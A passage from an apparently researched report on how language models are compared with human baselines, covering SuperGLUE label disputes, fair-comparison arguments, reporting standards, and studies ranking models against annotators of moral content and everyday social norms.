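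The paper doesn't estimate what share of the labels is wrong, so its examples can't show how far the scores are off. Wrong labels favour systems only if the errors follow a pattern that systems can learn from the training data and people can't see. If the errors are random, a careful person and a good system lose the same number of points.

Declerck and colleagues describe such patterns in CB, where the label is usually "true" when the exact words of the statement appear in the passage, and "false" when a phrase such as "don't think" comes before them. They also cite experiments in which systems judged whether a second sentence followed from a first without seeing the first. These systems did better than always giving the most common answer, partly because crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction tended to use negative words. In another experiment, the system BART answered 76% of a set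 of factual questions correctly, but under 2% of those for which neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

These experiments show that models can score high for reasons other than understanding, but they don't measure how much of any particular SuperGLUE score those reasons account for.

### Twenty-five people in Copenhagen

Declerck and colleagues also ran a small test at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022. They gave 25 participants six items from WiC, the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

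| Word | The two uses | Reference label | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | A dead phone line; a dedicated line | Same | 11 | 14 |
| love | A mother's love; the theater as a first love | Different | 9 | 16 |
| work | Dough that doesn't work easily; work the phones | Different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | Fall asleep; fall to pieces | Same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | A depressing picture of life in Poland; no clear picture of himself | Different | 18 | 7 |
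| take | Take sugar in coffee; take a reading of a tremor | Different | 4 | 21 |

The majority matched the reference label on three of the six items: "love", "work" and "take". Of the 149 individual votes, 78 (52%) matched, about what random guessing would produce.

The four people whose answers set WiC's official human score each got between 79% and 82% right. Those scores would be very unlikely if most of the test were like these six items, so the items were probably chosen for their difficulty. The three that the majority got "wrong" also appear in the paper's list of doubtful labels. Declerck and colleagues don't explain how they picked the items or give the participants' first languages, although they ask benchmark builders to publish this kind of detail.

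Even so, more than two thirds of the voters rejected the reference labels for "fall" and "picture", and a larger panel would probably have rejected them too. Under some WiC labels, then, the answer most people would give is scored as wrong, though six hand-picked items can't show how many labels have this problem.

Two of WiC's creators have since reached a similar view of the task. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) had people review language models' mistakes on new WiC-style items. Many of the mistakes came from ambiguous labels or from models drawing finer distinctions than the annotators had. The task doesn't specify how different two uses of a word must be to count as different senses. In one item, the label treats a social club and a club that makes administrative decisions as the same sense of "club", but a model called them different.

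Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman. They add that, without properly designed comparisons, "we cannot even claim the opposite", namely that people are still better. People who cite the paper as proof of human superiority therefore overstate its conclusion.

### The danger of claiming too little

Samuel Bowman, one of the benchmarks' creators, warned about the opposite mistake in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021). He argues that researchers reacting against hype often describe AI systems as weaker than they are. Although his paper predates the one by Declerck and colleagues, it contains the best answer to anyone who takes their criticism too far.

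Bowman's main example is a 2017 experiment on SQuAD, in which researchers added misleading text to the passages. The text didn't fool people, but the F1 score of the best system the researchers studied fell from 81 to 39. Later papers still cited the result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". By then BERT, from 2018, had scored 64 on the same altered passages, and XLNet, from 2019, had scored 69, halving the error in two years.

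Published analyses lag behind new models partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. A reader of this literature sees the successes of the newest systems next to the failures of systems about three years older, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are fake.

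Bowman also criticises test sets made up of items that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test by design, and similar models do badly however capable they are. The same method could produce a test on which a careful person would score zero, because people legitimately disagree about many items.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was built to trick it or a similar model. Declerck and colleagues only partly meet this standard. They name BERT in describing its failures on tests designed to expose shortcuts, but BERT was more than four years old by then, and the systems at the top of the SuperGLUE leaderboard were much better.

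Bowman has practical concerns too. A company that sees its system working well will stop listening to researchers who say it understands nothing, even when they warn about real harms such as bias. Underestimating systems also leaves society less time to prepare for more capable ones.

A flawed human baseline also does not show that a model is weak. If the MultiRC workers were careless, the true human score is higher than the published one, but the model's score stays the same.

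### How a model can beat every annotator

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) call the evaluation of many language tasks broken and describe how a model could get a superhuman score without understanding language better than people do.

Most American English speakers, for example, would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some would say it does, and regulators have agreed with them. Someone taking the test reports their own view, whereas a model trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn to predict the most common view, which is what the answer key contains.

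Suppose that 80% of a test's items are clear and everyone gets them right. On the other 20%, people split 70 to 30, and the reference label is the view of the 70%. The average person then scores

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$$

A majority vote of five people matches the more common view on 83.7% of the disputed items and scores 96.7% overall. A model that always predicts the more common view scores 100%, six points above the average person, even though nobody in this example has misread anything.

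The 20% is realistic, since Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found about that share of items significantly ambiguous across several datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. The size of the effect on GLUE or SuperGLUE is unknown because it depends on how people split on each item, though it should be small on tasks like COPA, where the workers' majority was always right. But the effect is a specific reason to compare models with a panel as well as with individuals, because a large enough panel also finds the common view and the model's advantage disappears.

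### Comparable conditions

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on the study of animals and infants to separate what a creature knows (its competence) from what it does in a given test (its performance). Babies know that things fall, and they stare longer, as if surprised, when researchers show them an object that floats without support. They still drop their toys, but this is because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

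Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and takes the examples from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Some changes to a photograph fool a network but are too small for people to see. When researchers made a network look through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to make it mistake a cat for a dog also made the cat look more like a dog to people.
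- Give people the machine's limits. A network labelled a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one knows that it had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such a list tended to agree with the network more often than chance would predict.
- Give each a version of the task that suits it. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards use water for rodents and money for adults, because dollars would mean nothing to a rat.

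Firestone is mostly concerned with machines that fail, but the argument applies to people too. The GLUE crowdworkers scored low on the Quora questions, but nobody could explain the labelling rule to them, so their score is weak evidence of whether they can tell if two questions mean the same thing.

If critics explain away every human mistake as the result of low pay, poor instructions or too little practice, they end up comparing machines with an ideal person whom nobody has tested. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and points out that researchers have examined the machines' scores much more sceptically than the human ones. The remedy is to test better-prepared people, as the Berkeley researchers did on ImageNet, rather than assume how well they would do.

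### Is equal training possible?

Equal training is hard to define. Nangia and Bowman came close to giving people and models the same number of labelled examples when they cut BERT's training data, but matching the number of examples ignores what each had already learned. Equal training time would be no better, since a computer processes far more text in an hour than a person does. Firestone accepts that making conditions equal is sometimes impossible or undesirable.

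Conditions during the test are easier to match. Unlike BERT, current language models can answer the same items as a crowdworker after reading the same page of instructions and the same 20 examples. One important remaining difference is that a model may have seen the test itself during training, which is why Zhou and colleagues built new WiC items.

Their experiment also shows how much instructions matter. They tested six open models with and without a list of the word's possible meanings. When the models did not reason step by step, the list raised average accuracy from 67.7% to 71.9% on items with fine distinctions and from 74.9% to 81.0% on items with broader ones. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the definitions. Definitions would also have helped WiC's human annotators, as its creators acknowledged, so a fair comparison would give the list to both models and annotators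 or to neither.

What counts as a fair comparison also depends on its purpose. A company choosing between software and staff should compare a fully trained system with fully trained staff, each working as they would on the job. Someone who wants to know whether a model understands English as well as a person needs a different human score, because that comparison has to remove whatever stops either side from showing what it knows.

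### Where models stand now

Declerck and colleagues also reported ChatGPT's scores on SuperGLUE tasks in early 2023: 86.8 on BoolQ, 85.2 on RTE, 64.6 on WiC and 58.0 on COPA, where chance is 50. They judged these results far below human level and set them aside. Unlike the human panels and the specialised systems, ChatGPT had no training examples for the tasks. The scores describe a model more than three years old, so citing them as the present state of language models would be the mistake Bowman warns about.

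SuperGLUE had little left to measure by then. The best of the specialised systems in 2023 scored 99.4 on COPA, 98.6 on the pronoun task and 96.0 on RTE. On WiC, the top five all scored between 77.1 and 77.7. A problem with the labels is at least as likely as a shared lack of ability to explain why five different systems stopped so close together.

Developers of the leading models of 2026 don't appear to publish SuperGLUE scores, so the evidence on current models comes from similar tasks. On the new WiC items with fine distinctions, the best of the six open models in Zhou and colleagues' study scored 75.2% without the list of meanings and 80.4% with it. On the items with broader distinctions, the best scores were 89.3% without the list and 96.1% with it. These models are well behind the best of 2026, and the official human score of 80% was measured on different items.

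*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that models generally outscored people on a word-formation test in English and Spanish. One model, Mistral, got every English item right, while people averaged 84.8%. In Spanish, four models had perfect scores and people averaged 95.6%. The human figures are averages of individual scores, so they don't show how a panel would have done.

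The evidence suggests that general-purpose models now do at least as well as a typical lightly trained person on short English tasks of this kind. Kearns writes that models exceed average human accuracy on so many benchmarks that some researchers worry about running out of hard ones. For most SuperGLUE tasks, it is unknown whether models also beat well-prepared people, because nobody has remeasured human performance as carefully as the Berkeley team did on ImageNet.

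### What researchers now report

Requirements for human baselines have become more specific since 2023. The 2025 standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full marks, a developer must also explain how it recruited and motivated participants, how long they spent on a typical question, how uncertain the human score is and how the human test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline must justify leaving it out and offer another point of comparison.

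The *STREAM* standard includes an invented example of good practice, in which 15 experts with doctorates have eight hours and are paid $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. ReCoRD's workers earned less than a fiftieth of that hourly rate. But *STREAM* covers only how developers report their tests, so a developer can meet the standard with a badly run baseline by describing it fully.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard they had helped write to reports that AI companies had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included no human scores for a test of practical virology, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports did. When they added expert scores to Google's results, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six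 tests and close to them on the other three.

Reed and colleagues' own comparison repeats the old problem. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this difference. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the one-answer version and 44% on the harder one, though the two versions used slightly different sets of questions. This suggests that a model could seem to beat the experts by many points just because it took the easier test.

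Research papers still report human baselines poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 have a human baseline, and only one of the 49 states a time limit for the people who took the test.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 language-research papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people rated text written by AI models. They checked each paper for 20 details and expected about 15 or 16 to apply to most studies, but the median paper reported seven. Only 29% reported what the raters earned, about half included the raters' instructions, and none calculated in advance how many items they needed. The most common panel had three people. These raters were judging models' work rather than taking the same test, so the survey is only indirect evidence about human baselines. It was also lenient, because Mei and colleagues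 gave credit for any mention of a detail.

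## Models ranked against people who label moral content, 2025

In 2025 two research teams reported that language models label the moral content of text better than most human annotators. Both teams built their reference labels from the answers of the annotators they were ranking, because there is no independent way to determine, for example, whether a comment appeals to loyalty.

### Five kinds of moral language

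The labels come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed. It sorts moral concerns into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which some papers call purity). Each foundation covers a virtue and the opposite vice, so a post about cruelty counts under care. Annotators mark every foundation a text expresses, if any. For example, a post that urges people to stand with the troops expresses loyalty, and one that calls marriage sacred expresses sanctity.

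The task is to detect moral language, not to judge right and wrong. Someone can recognise an appeal to authority in a post and still think the post is mistaken. Doing well on the task is therefore not evidence that a model gives good moral advice.

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled posts. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues), trained undergraduates labelled about 35,000 tweets. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), 27 undergraduates trained for two months, and the five most reliable and committed then labelled most of the comments.

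Both teams asked annotators to be consistent but told them not to put agreement ahead of their own judgment. Hoover and colleagues write that for this kind of label, "ground truth is, by definition, subjective". Any later study that scores these annotators by their agreement with each other therefore penalises them for using their own judgment, as they were asked to do.

### GPT-4 against the majority

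Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, compared several models with the six people who had labelled the Reddit comments on everyday life. For each annotator in turn, they used the majority vote of the other five as the reference label and scored both that annotator and the models against it. This is fair in one respect, since neither the annotator being scored nor the models influence the reference label.

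The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4, the best of the models, classified comments first by whether they had any moral content and then by which foundations they expressed. The averages give more weight to annotators who labelled more comments.

| | Average annotator | GPT-4 | Best annotator | GPT-4 on the same comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
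| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Sanctity | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| **Overall** | **0.59** | **0.66** | **0.71** | **0.69** |

GPT-4 beat the average annotator but not the best one. The large human lead on authority means little. Every published recall score (the share of true cases caught) for that label is a multiple of a quarter, which suggests that only about four comments carried it. By the same reasoning, the sanctity comparison rests on about 14 comments and the loyalty comparison on about 18.

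GPT-4 had a higher F1 score than four of the six annotators on the simpler question of whether a comment had any moral content. Each comparison used the comments that annotator had labelled.

Bulla and colleagues give a modest explanation of the result. The reference is an average of human judgments, and GPT-4 may be closer to that average than a typical person is. Bowman and Dahl described the same effect for language benchmarks. On this reading, GPT-4 is good at predicting what a group of annotators would say, a skill related to predicting public opinion. But Bulla and colleagues compared GPT-4 only with individuals, so their study doesn't show how it would compare with the combined vote of a second panel.

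The study also left out many of the hardest comments. It dropped the whole French politics section because annotators agreed too little. It excluded other comments that had a single annotator, uncertain annotators, or both moral and non-moral labels. Of the 5,366 comments on everyday life, 2,837 remained, so the results describe performance on the clearer half of the material.

### One model, two opposite results

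In July 2025, Skórski and Landowska's *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* counted a text as expressing a moral foundation if any annotator thought it did, a more inclusive rule than a majority vote. By that standard, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity. The paper concludes that language models have "fundamental limitations" in detecting moral content.

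DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the corpus, missed only 13.1% but wrongly flagged 29.3% of the other comments, compared with 6.4% for Claude. DeBERTa could learn the inclusive rule from thousands of labelled examples. Claude, working from a prompt, was in much the same position as the GLUE crowdworkers who had to guess Quora's rule for duplicate questions.

This rule can't be used to rank people, because one annotator's "yes" makes the label positive, so nobody could have a false positive on a text they helped label.

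A month later, the same researchers reported the opposite result. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7.9% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity, while the average annotator missed 55.4%. The main difference between the two studies is how the researchers decided which comments expressed sanctity. A different prompt is unlikely to explain most of the change, since a more elaborate prompt in the July study only reduced Claude's misses from 69.5% to 60.5%.

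### Estimating the labels and the annotators together

Skorski and Landowska used a version of the 1979 Dawid-Skene method in the August paper. The method estimates each text's unknown true label together with each annotator's reliability, so a more reliable annotator's answer counts for more.

Each annotator has two error rates for a foundation: how often they miss it when it is present, and how often they report it when it is absent. The researchers estimated all the quantities at once by numerical optimisation, but the logic is easier to follow as a loop:

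1. Assume that every annotator is right more often than wrong.
2. Use everyone's answers to calculate the probability that each text expresses the foundation.
3. Compare each annotator's answers with those probabilities, and revise the estimate of that person's error rates.
4. Recalculate the probabilities with the new error rates, and repeat until nothing changes much.

The calculation in the second step is

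$$\Pr(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the true label of text $i$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of texts whose true label is $k$. The term $\theta_{jk,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ would give the answer they gave, $y_{ij}$, if the true label were $k$.

Suppose that 10% of comments express a foundation, and that three annotators each catch half of those and wrongly flag 6% of the rest, which is close to the paper's human averages for Reddit. One says yes and two say no. The probability that the comment expresses the foundation is

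$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.5^3}{0.10 \times 0.5^3 + 0.90 \times 0.06 \times 0.94^2} \approx 0.21$$

A majority vote would record a plain "no", and the inclusive rule would record "yes". The main advantage of the Dawid-Skene method is that it keeps the uncertainty. Skorski and Landowska argue that a bare majority discards subtle moral content and that the Dawid-Skene method is a compromise between the two stricter rules.

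Multiplying the probabilities assumes that annotators make errors independently, given the true label. Shared blind spots would make annotators who agree look more reliable than they are, so this assumption may favour the human annotators.

### What the percentile ranks mean

Skorski and Landowska applied the method to three collections:

- **Twitter:** 33,686 tweets with 128,454 annotations from 23 trained annotators.
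- **News:** 54,867 passages with 73,001 annotations from 654 crowdworkers.
- **Reddit:** 17,885 comments with 61,226 annotations from six trained annotators.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on all three datasets, and GPT-5 mini on the news passages. Each model read one text at a time and marked each foundation true or false. The researchers added one model at a time to the group of human annotators, estimated error rates for the model and the annotators, and ranked them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of true cases marked true and the share of false cases marked false.

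Their headline is that models typically rank in the top 25% of annotators. The table gives the percentile ranks.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any moral content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Twitter, 23 people** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 71 | 79 | 83 | 100 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63 | 71 | 75 | 79 | 96 | 42 |
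| **News, 654 people** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 91 | 78 | 75 | 84 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98 | 85 | 93 | 89 | 77 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81 | 76 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 92 |
| **Reddit, six people** | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 43 | 86 | 86 | 100 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 43 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 14 |

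For single moral foundations, the headline claim fairly summarizes the results of the three main models, which reached the 75th percentile or higher in 38 of 45 comparisons. GPT-5 mini did so on only two of the five foundations and was slightly below the middle on the other three.

The Reddit percentiles are less precise than they sound. Each comes from ranking one model alongside six people, so only seven values are possible, in steps of one seventh. A percentile of 100 means the model beat all six people, 86 means it beat five, and 14 means it came last.

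Beating all six is still some evidence of a high rank among trained annotators. If the six were a random sample, a model better than 75% of trained annotators would beat them all 18% of the time ($0.75^6$), and one better than 61% would do so about 5% of the time. A perfect score on Reddit is therefore consistent with anything from a moderately good rank to the top. But the main Reddit annotators weren't a random sample. Trager and colleagues picked them partly for their reliability, which makes them harder to beat.

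The news ranking includes far more people, but they were weaker raters. Their balanced accuracy averaged between 62% and 64% on the five foundations, where random guessing would give 50%. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other much less than the trained annotators did.

The last column of the table, which covers whether a text has any moral content, doesn't fit the headline. The models rank near the middle on Twitter, and two of the three come last on Reddit. The average Reddit annotator had a balanced accuracy of 75%, ahead of Claude's 74%, DeepSeek's 68% and Llama's 62%. The models' high ranks on news are weak evidence, because the researchers call this category unreliable for that collection, where annotators recorded only the moral content they found.

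False alarms are a likely cause. A text counts as moral if it gets at least one of the five foundation labels, so each label adds another chance of a false alarm. On Reddit, the models wrongly flagged an average of about 17% of comments for each foundation, and people about 6%. If those errors were independent, a model would put at least one wrong label on 61% of comments with no moral content, and a person on 26%. Real errors overlap, so the true figures will be lower, but people would still wrongly label fewer comments than the models.

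### Models that help to write the answer key

Because the model joins the annotators, its answers help determine the reference labels. In the Reddit example above, one person said yes and two said no, which gave a probability of 21%. If we add a language model that flags 85% of true cases and wrongly flags 17% of the others, roughly the average for the three models on Reddit, the probability rises to 57% when the model's label is yes and falls to 5% when it is no. The model's label therefore decides which way the reference leans, and a yes means that the two people who said no probably missed a true case.

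If the model labels each text once, it supplies about 21% of the labels for Twitter, 23% for Reddit and 43% for news. The news figure is the most worrying because the passages have so few annotations that at least two thirds of them must have had only one human annotator.

On those passages the reference depends on one crowdworker and one model, and when they disagree, the method gives more weight to the model's answer. At the paper's average error rates for news, a "no" from the person and a "yes" from the model make the odds that the foundation is present about four times higher, while a "yes" from the person and a "no" from the model lower the odds by more than a quarter.

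This can't account for the whole result. People's labels also help set the reference, and a model that answered at random would agree with others only by chance and get little weight. The problem is smaller on Reddit and Twitter, where most texts have three or more human annotators. The size of the effect is unknown, but a simple way to measure it would be to estimate the reference labels from people alone, leaving out each person's own labels when scoring them, as Bulla and colleagues did, and see how far the models' ranks fall.

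### Missed content and false alarms

Averaged over the three collections and five foundations, people missed 52.7% of the moral content and raised false alarms on 10.1% of the texts without it. The models missed 19.4% and raised false alarms on 16.1%. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of error equal weight:

$$\text{People: } \frac{47.3 + 89.9}{2} = 68.6\% \qquad \text{Models: } \frac{80.6 + 83.9}{2} \approx 82.3\%$$

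Models score much higher than people when texts that express the moral foundation and texts that don't are weighted equally. Plain accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly, depends on how many texts express the foundation. If that share is $p$, people label $0.473p + 0.899(1-p)$ of the texts correctly and models label $0.806p + 0.839(1-p)$ correctly. The two are equal when $p$ is about 15%, with people more accurate below that share and models more accurate above it.

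| Share of texts that express the foundation | People's accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.8% | 83.7% |
| 15% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| 30% | 77.1% | 82.9% |

This illustration uses averages, and no annotator or model has exactly these error rates. The break-even point also differs between collections. Using each collection's own averages, it is about 25% on Reddit and 24% on Twitter. On news, the models make fewer errors of both kinds, so they do better at any share.

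A given moral label often applies to only a small share of texts. In Hoover and colleagues' dataset, a majority vote of annotators assigned degradation, the vice paired with sanctity, to about 2% of tweets on All Lives Matter and 14% of those on Hurricane Sandy. The researchers had picked tweets likely to contain moral language, so the shares are probably lower among ordinary tweets.

Plain accuracy isn't the better measure, though, because if 5% of texts express a foundation, someone who never reports it is right 95% of the time and beats both people and models. At that share, only about one in five of the texts flagged by either people or models would express the foundation, but the models would find 40 of every 50 such texts and people only 24. A researcher who wants to find rare examples and then check them by hand would do better with the models, but counting how often a foundation occurs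 would require correcting for errors in both cases.

The averages also don't show that some false-alarm rates were very high. Claude Sonnet 4 found care in 35.8% of the tweets that didn't express it, compared with 6.9% for the average annotator.

### Do people miss moral content?

Skorski and Landowska interpret the difference in error rates as evidence that people under-detect moral content. Moral language is often implicit, and annotators must pick up weak signals without speculating about what the writer meant. If most annotators are too cautious, a majority vote will miss many real cases, and a model that finds those cases will appear to be wrong.

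To check this, the researchers asked an independent expert to judge posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert agreed with the model's labels in most cases. In one, a commenter asks whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". Claude marked care, fairness and authority in the comment, where no annotator had found any moral language.

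The check shows that some of the models' apparent false alarms correctly identified moral content, but it relied on one expert, much as ImageNet's human score relied on one trained person in 2014. It also covered only posts where the model had found more moral content than the people had, so the expert could not catch any that the model had missed. A stronger test would use several experts and a random sample of all disagreements, and would hide which answer came from the model.

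In another of the paper's examples, a commenter calls a therapist's behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful", and Claude marked all five foundations. Trained annotators are unlikely to have overlooked the word "immoral". The Reddit annotators had a separate label, "thin morality", for moral judgments that don't clearly refer to any foundation, so they may instead have noticed the judgment and decided that it didn't fit any of the five.

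*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), a German study, gives the under-detection argument some independent support. It covers the related but narrower task of finding passages that use moral values to back up a demand. Two student assistants, three more experienced researchers and five language models labelled the same 150 passages. The students found moralising in 23 to 24% of the passages, the researchers in 38% on average, and the models in 59%. In the corpus's own labels, which experts had reviewed, the figure was 49%.

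Inexperienced annotators missed a lot of moral content, but the models flagged too much. Becker and colleagues found that the models often flagged text for words such as "duty" or "responsibility", even in neutral descriptions or quotations. Other false positives were borderline cases that a reasonable person could have labelled either way.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the August ranking, but several papers from 2026 are relevant to its assumptions. The most important assumption is that each text has one true label, so an annotator who chooses a different one has made a mistake. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) tested classifiers on the Twitter corpus with and without a component that learns how each annotator labels. The component improved F1 scores for every foundation, by 6.8% for fairness and by 19 to 20% for authority and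 sanctity.

If a program can learn how a particular person labels authority, that person's disagreement with others comes from a stable view of what counts as an appeal to authority, not from carelessness. The Dawid-Skene method can't distinguish someone with a consistently narrower idea of authority from someone who misses it, so it ranks them lower. Part of the 52.7% of moral content that people "missed" may therefore be content that they wouldn't call moral, or would assign to another foundation.

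A small check in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) is more favourable to the models. It compared human ratings of moral foundations with the median rating of five models on 20 stories, each in English and Chinese. The models' median tracked human judgment and fell in roughly the same range as the human mean. The paper describes its figures as worst-case estimates because a large share of the stories were deliberately chosen to be hard. But this comparison can't show whether the models capture the views of people who differ from the mean.

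Models can agree with people on a label for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) collected labels and supporting reasons from people and models on 500 items about ethical judgments. The models often matched the majority's label but gave more or less weight than people did to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. The task was to give a moral verdict, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to labelling moral foundations. In foundation labelling, though, the reason is closer to being part of the label. If a model labels a comment as harm and people label it as fairness, the model is right that the comment has moral content but wrong on two of the five foundations.

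## Models compared with survey respondents and with one ethicist, 2023 to 2026

Other studies test moral judgment more directly than the labelling of moral language does. Some compare a model's answers with the average of many people's ratings of an action. In others, a model writes advice or explains why an act is wrong, and readers compare its text with a person's.

Predicting opinion, judging for oneself and giving answers that others rate as wise are separate abilities. Someone may think it is fine to sing on a bus and also know that most people disapprove, so their own judgment is a poor guide to how well they can predict the average opinion. Readers may also admire a well-written answer that gives bad advice.

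### Average moral ratings

In 2023 the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that a language model's moral ratings of short scenarios closely tracked the average ratings of Americans. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), Dillion, Liu and colleagues tested this again with a representative sample of 727 Americans. They used 144 scenarios, 72 from the 2023 study and 72 rewritten versions with different meanings, and a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The correlation with the average human ratings was 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for GPT-5.

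A high correlation means that a model ranks the scenarios much as people do, but its ratings can still differ considerably from theirs. The mean squared errors imply that GPT-3.5 typically missed the human average by about 1.4 points and GPT-5 by about one point. When the researchers split the human ratings into two random halves, the averages of the two halves differed by only 0.23 points. A second panel of people would therefore have predicted the average better than either model. The study didn't score individuals, so it can't show whether the models beat a typical person.

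The models did less well outside the United States. On 36 survey questions about family life in 32 countries, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated at 0.60 with the national averages. The fit was best for the United States and worst for Japan. Predictions for individuals were less accurate: when given a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and other details, Llama 3.3 produced answers that correlated at only 0.28 with that person's real ones.

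Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of the 2023 scenarios in ways that changed their meaning, and found that the models' ratings no longer matched people's well. Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one in which someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". When Dillion and colleagues rewrote scenarios themselves, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's were 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. This small drop makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the earlier results.

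### Ranking models on everyday norms

The claim that models outperform people at this kind of prediction comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used 555 scenarios, pairing 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a church. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The paper reports about 40 ratings per scenario, although these figures work out to an average of 50.

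The reference answer for each scenario is the average human rating. The researchers scored people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance between their answers and the reference answers. They asked each model about every scenario five times and averaged its replies.

| | Error, two-decimal estimates | Error, whole numbers | People outperformed, two-decimal estimates | People outperformed, whole numbers |
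|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The whole-number columns give the fairer comparison because people could answer only in whole numbers. The paper's abstract uses the two-decimal estimates for GPT-4.5's rank but the rounded ones for the other models' ranks.

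The larger problem is that people and models had different tasks. The participants said how appropriate they found each behaviour, while the models had to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. A participant with an unusual opinion therefore counts as inaccurate, even if they know what other people think.

The size of this effect can be estimated from the paper's figures. The median standard error of the averages is 0.32, which with 40 ratings per scenario implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about

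$$0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2.0$$

If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, one person's rating differs from the mean by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or 1.6 points. That is more than twice GPT-4.5's error, and it would be just as large if every participant knew the mean exactly but gave their own opinion. The ranking alone is therefore weak evidence that models know social norms better than people do.

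Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because someone who rates a behaviour as inappropriate is mainly reporting a norm they think others share, not a personal preference. They also suggest giving people and models the same task.

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports a later experiment in which six models and 320 people all estimated the average ratings of the same 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so their lead over individuals doesn't depend entirely on the mismatch between the tasks. People often gave extreme answers, as if the question were simply whether the behaviour was right or wrong. This gives some support to the argument that people don't sharply separate their own view from the norm.

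In the same experiment, the average of a panel's estimates was far more accurate than its members' individual estimates, because people made different errors. Averaging the models' estimates helped little, because the models tended to make the same errors. Combinations of people and models substantially outperformed either group alone.

The 2023 ratings suggest how small a panel would be enough to match one of the models. With a standard deviation of 2.0 and some sampling error in the reference averages, the mean rating of $m$ new people would have an expected error of about

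$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2.0^2}{m}+0.32^2}$$

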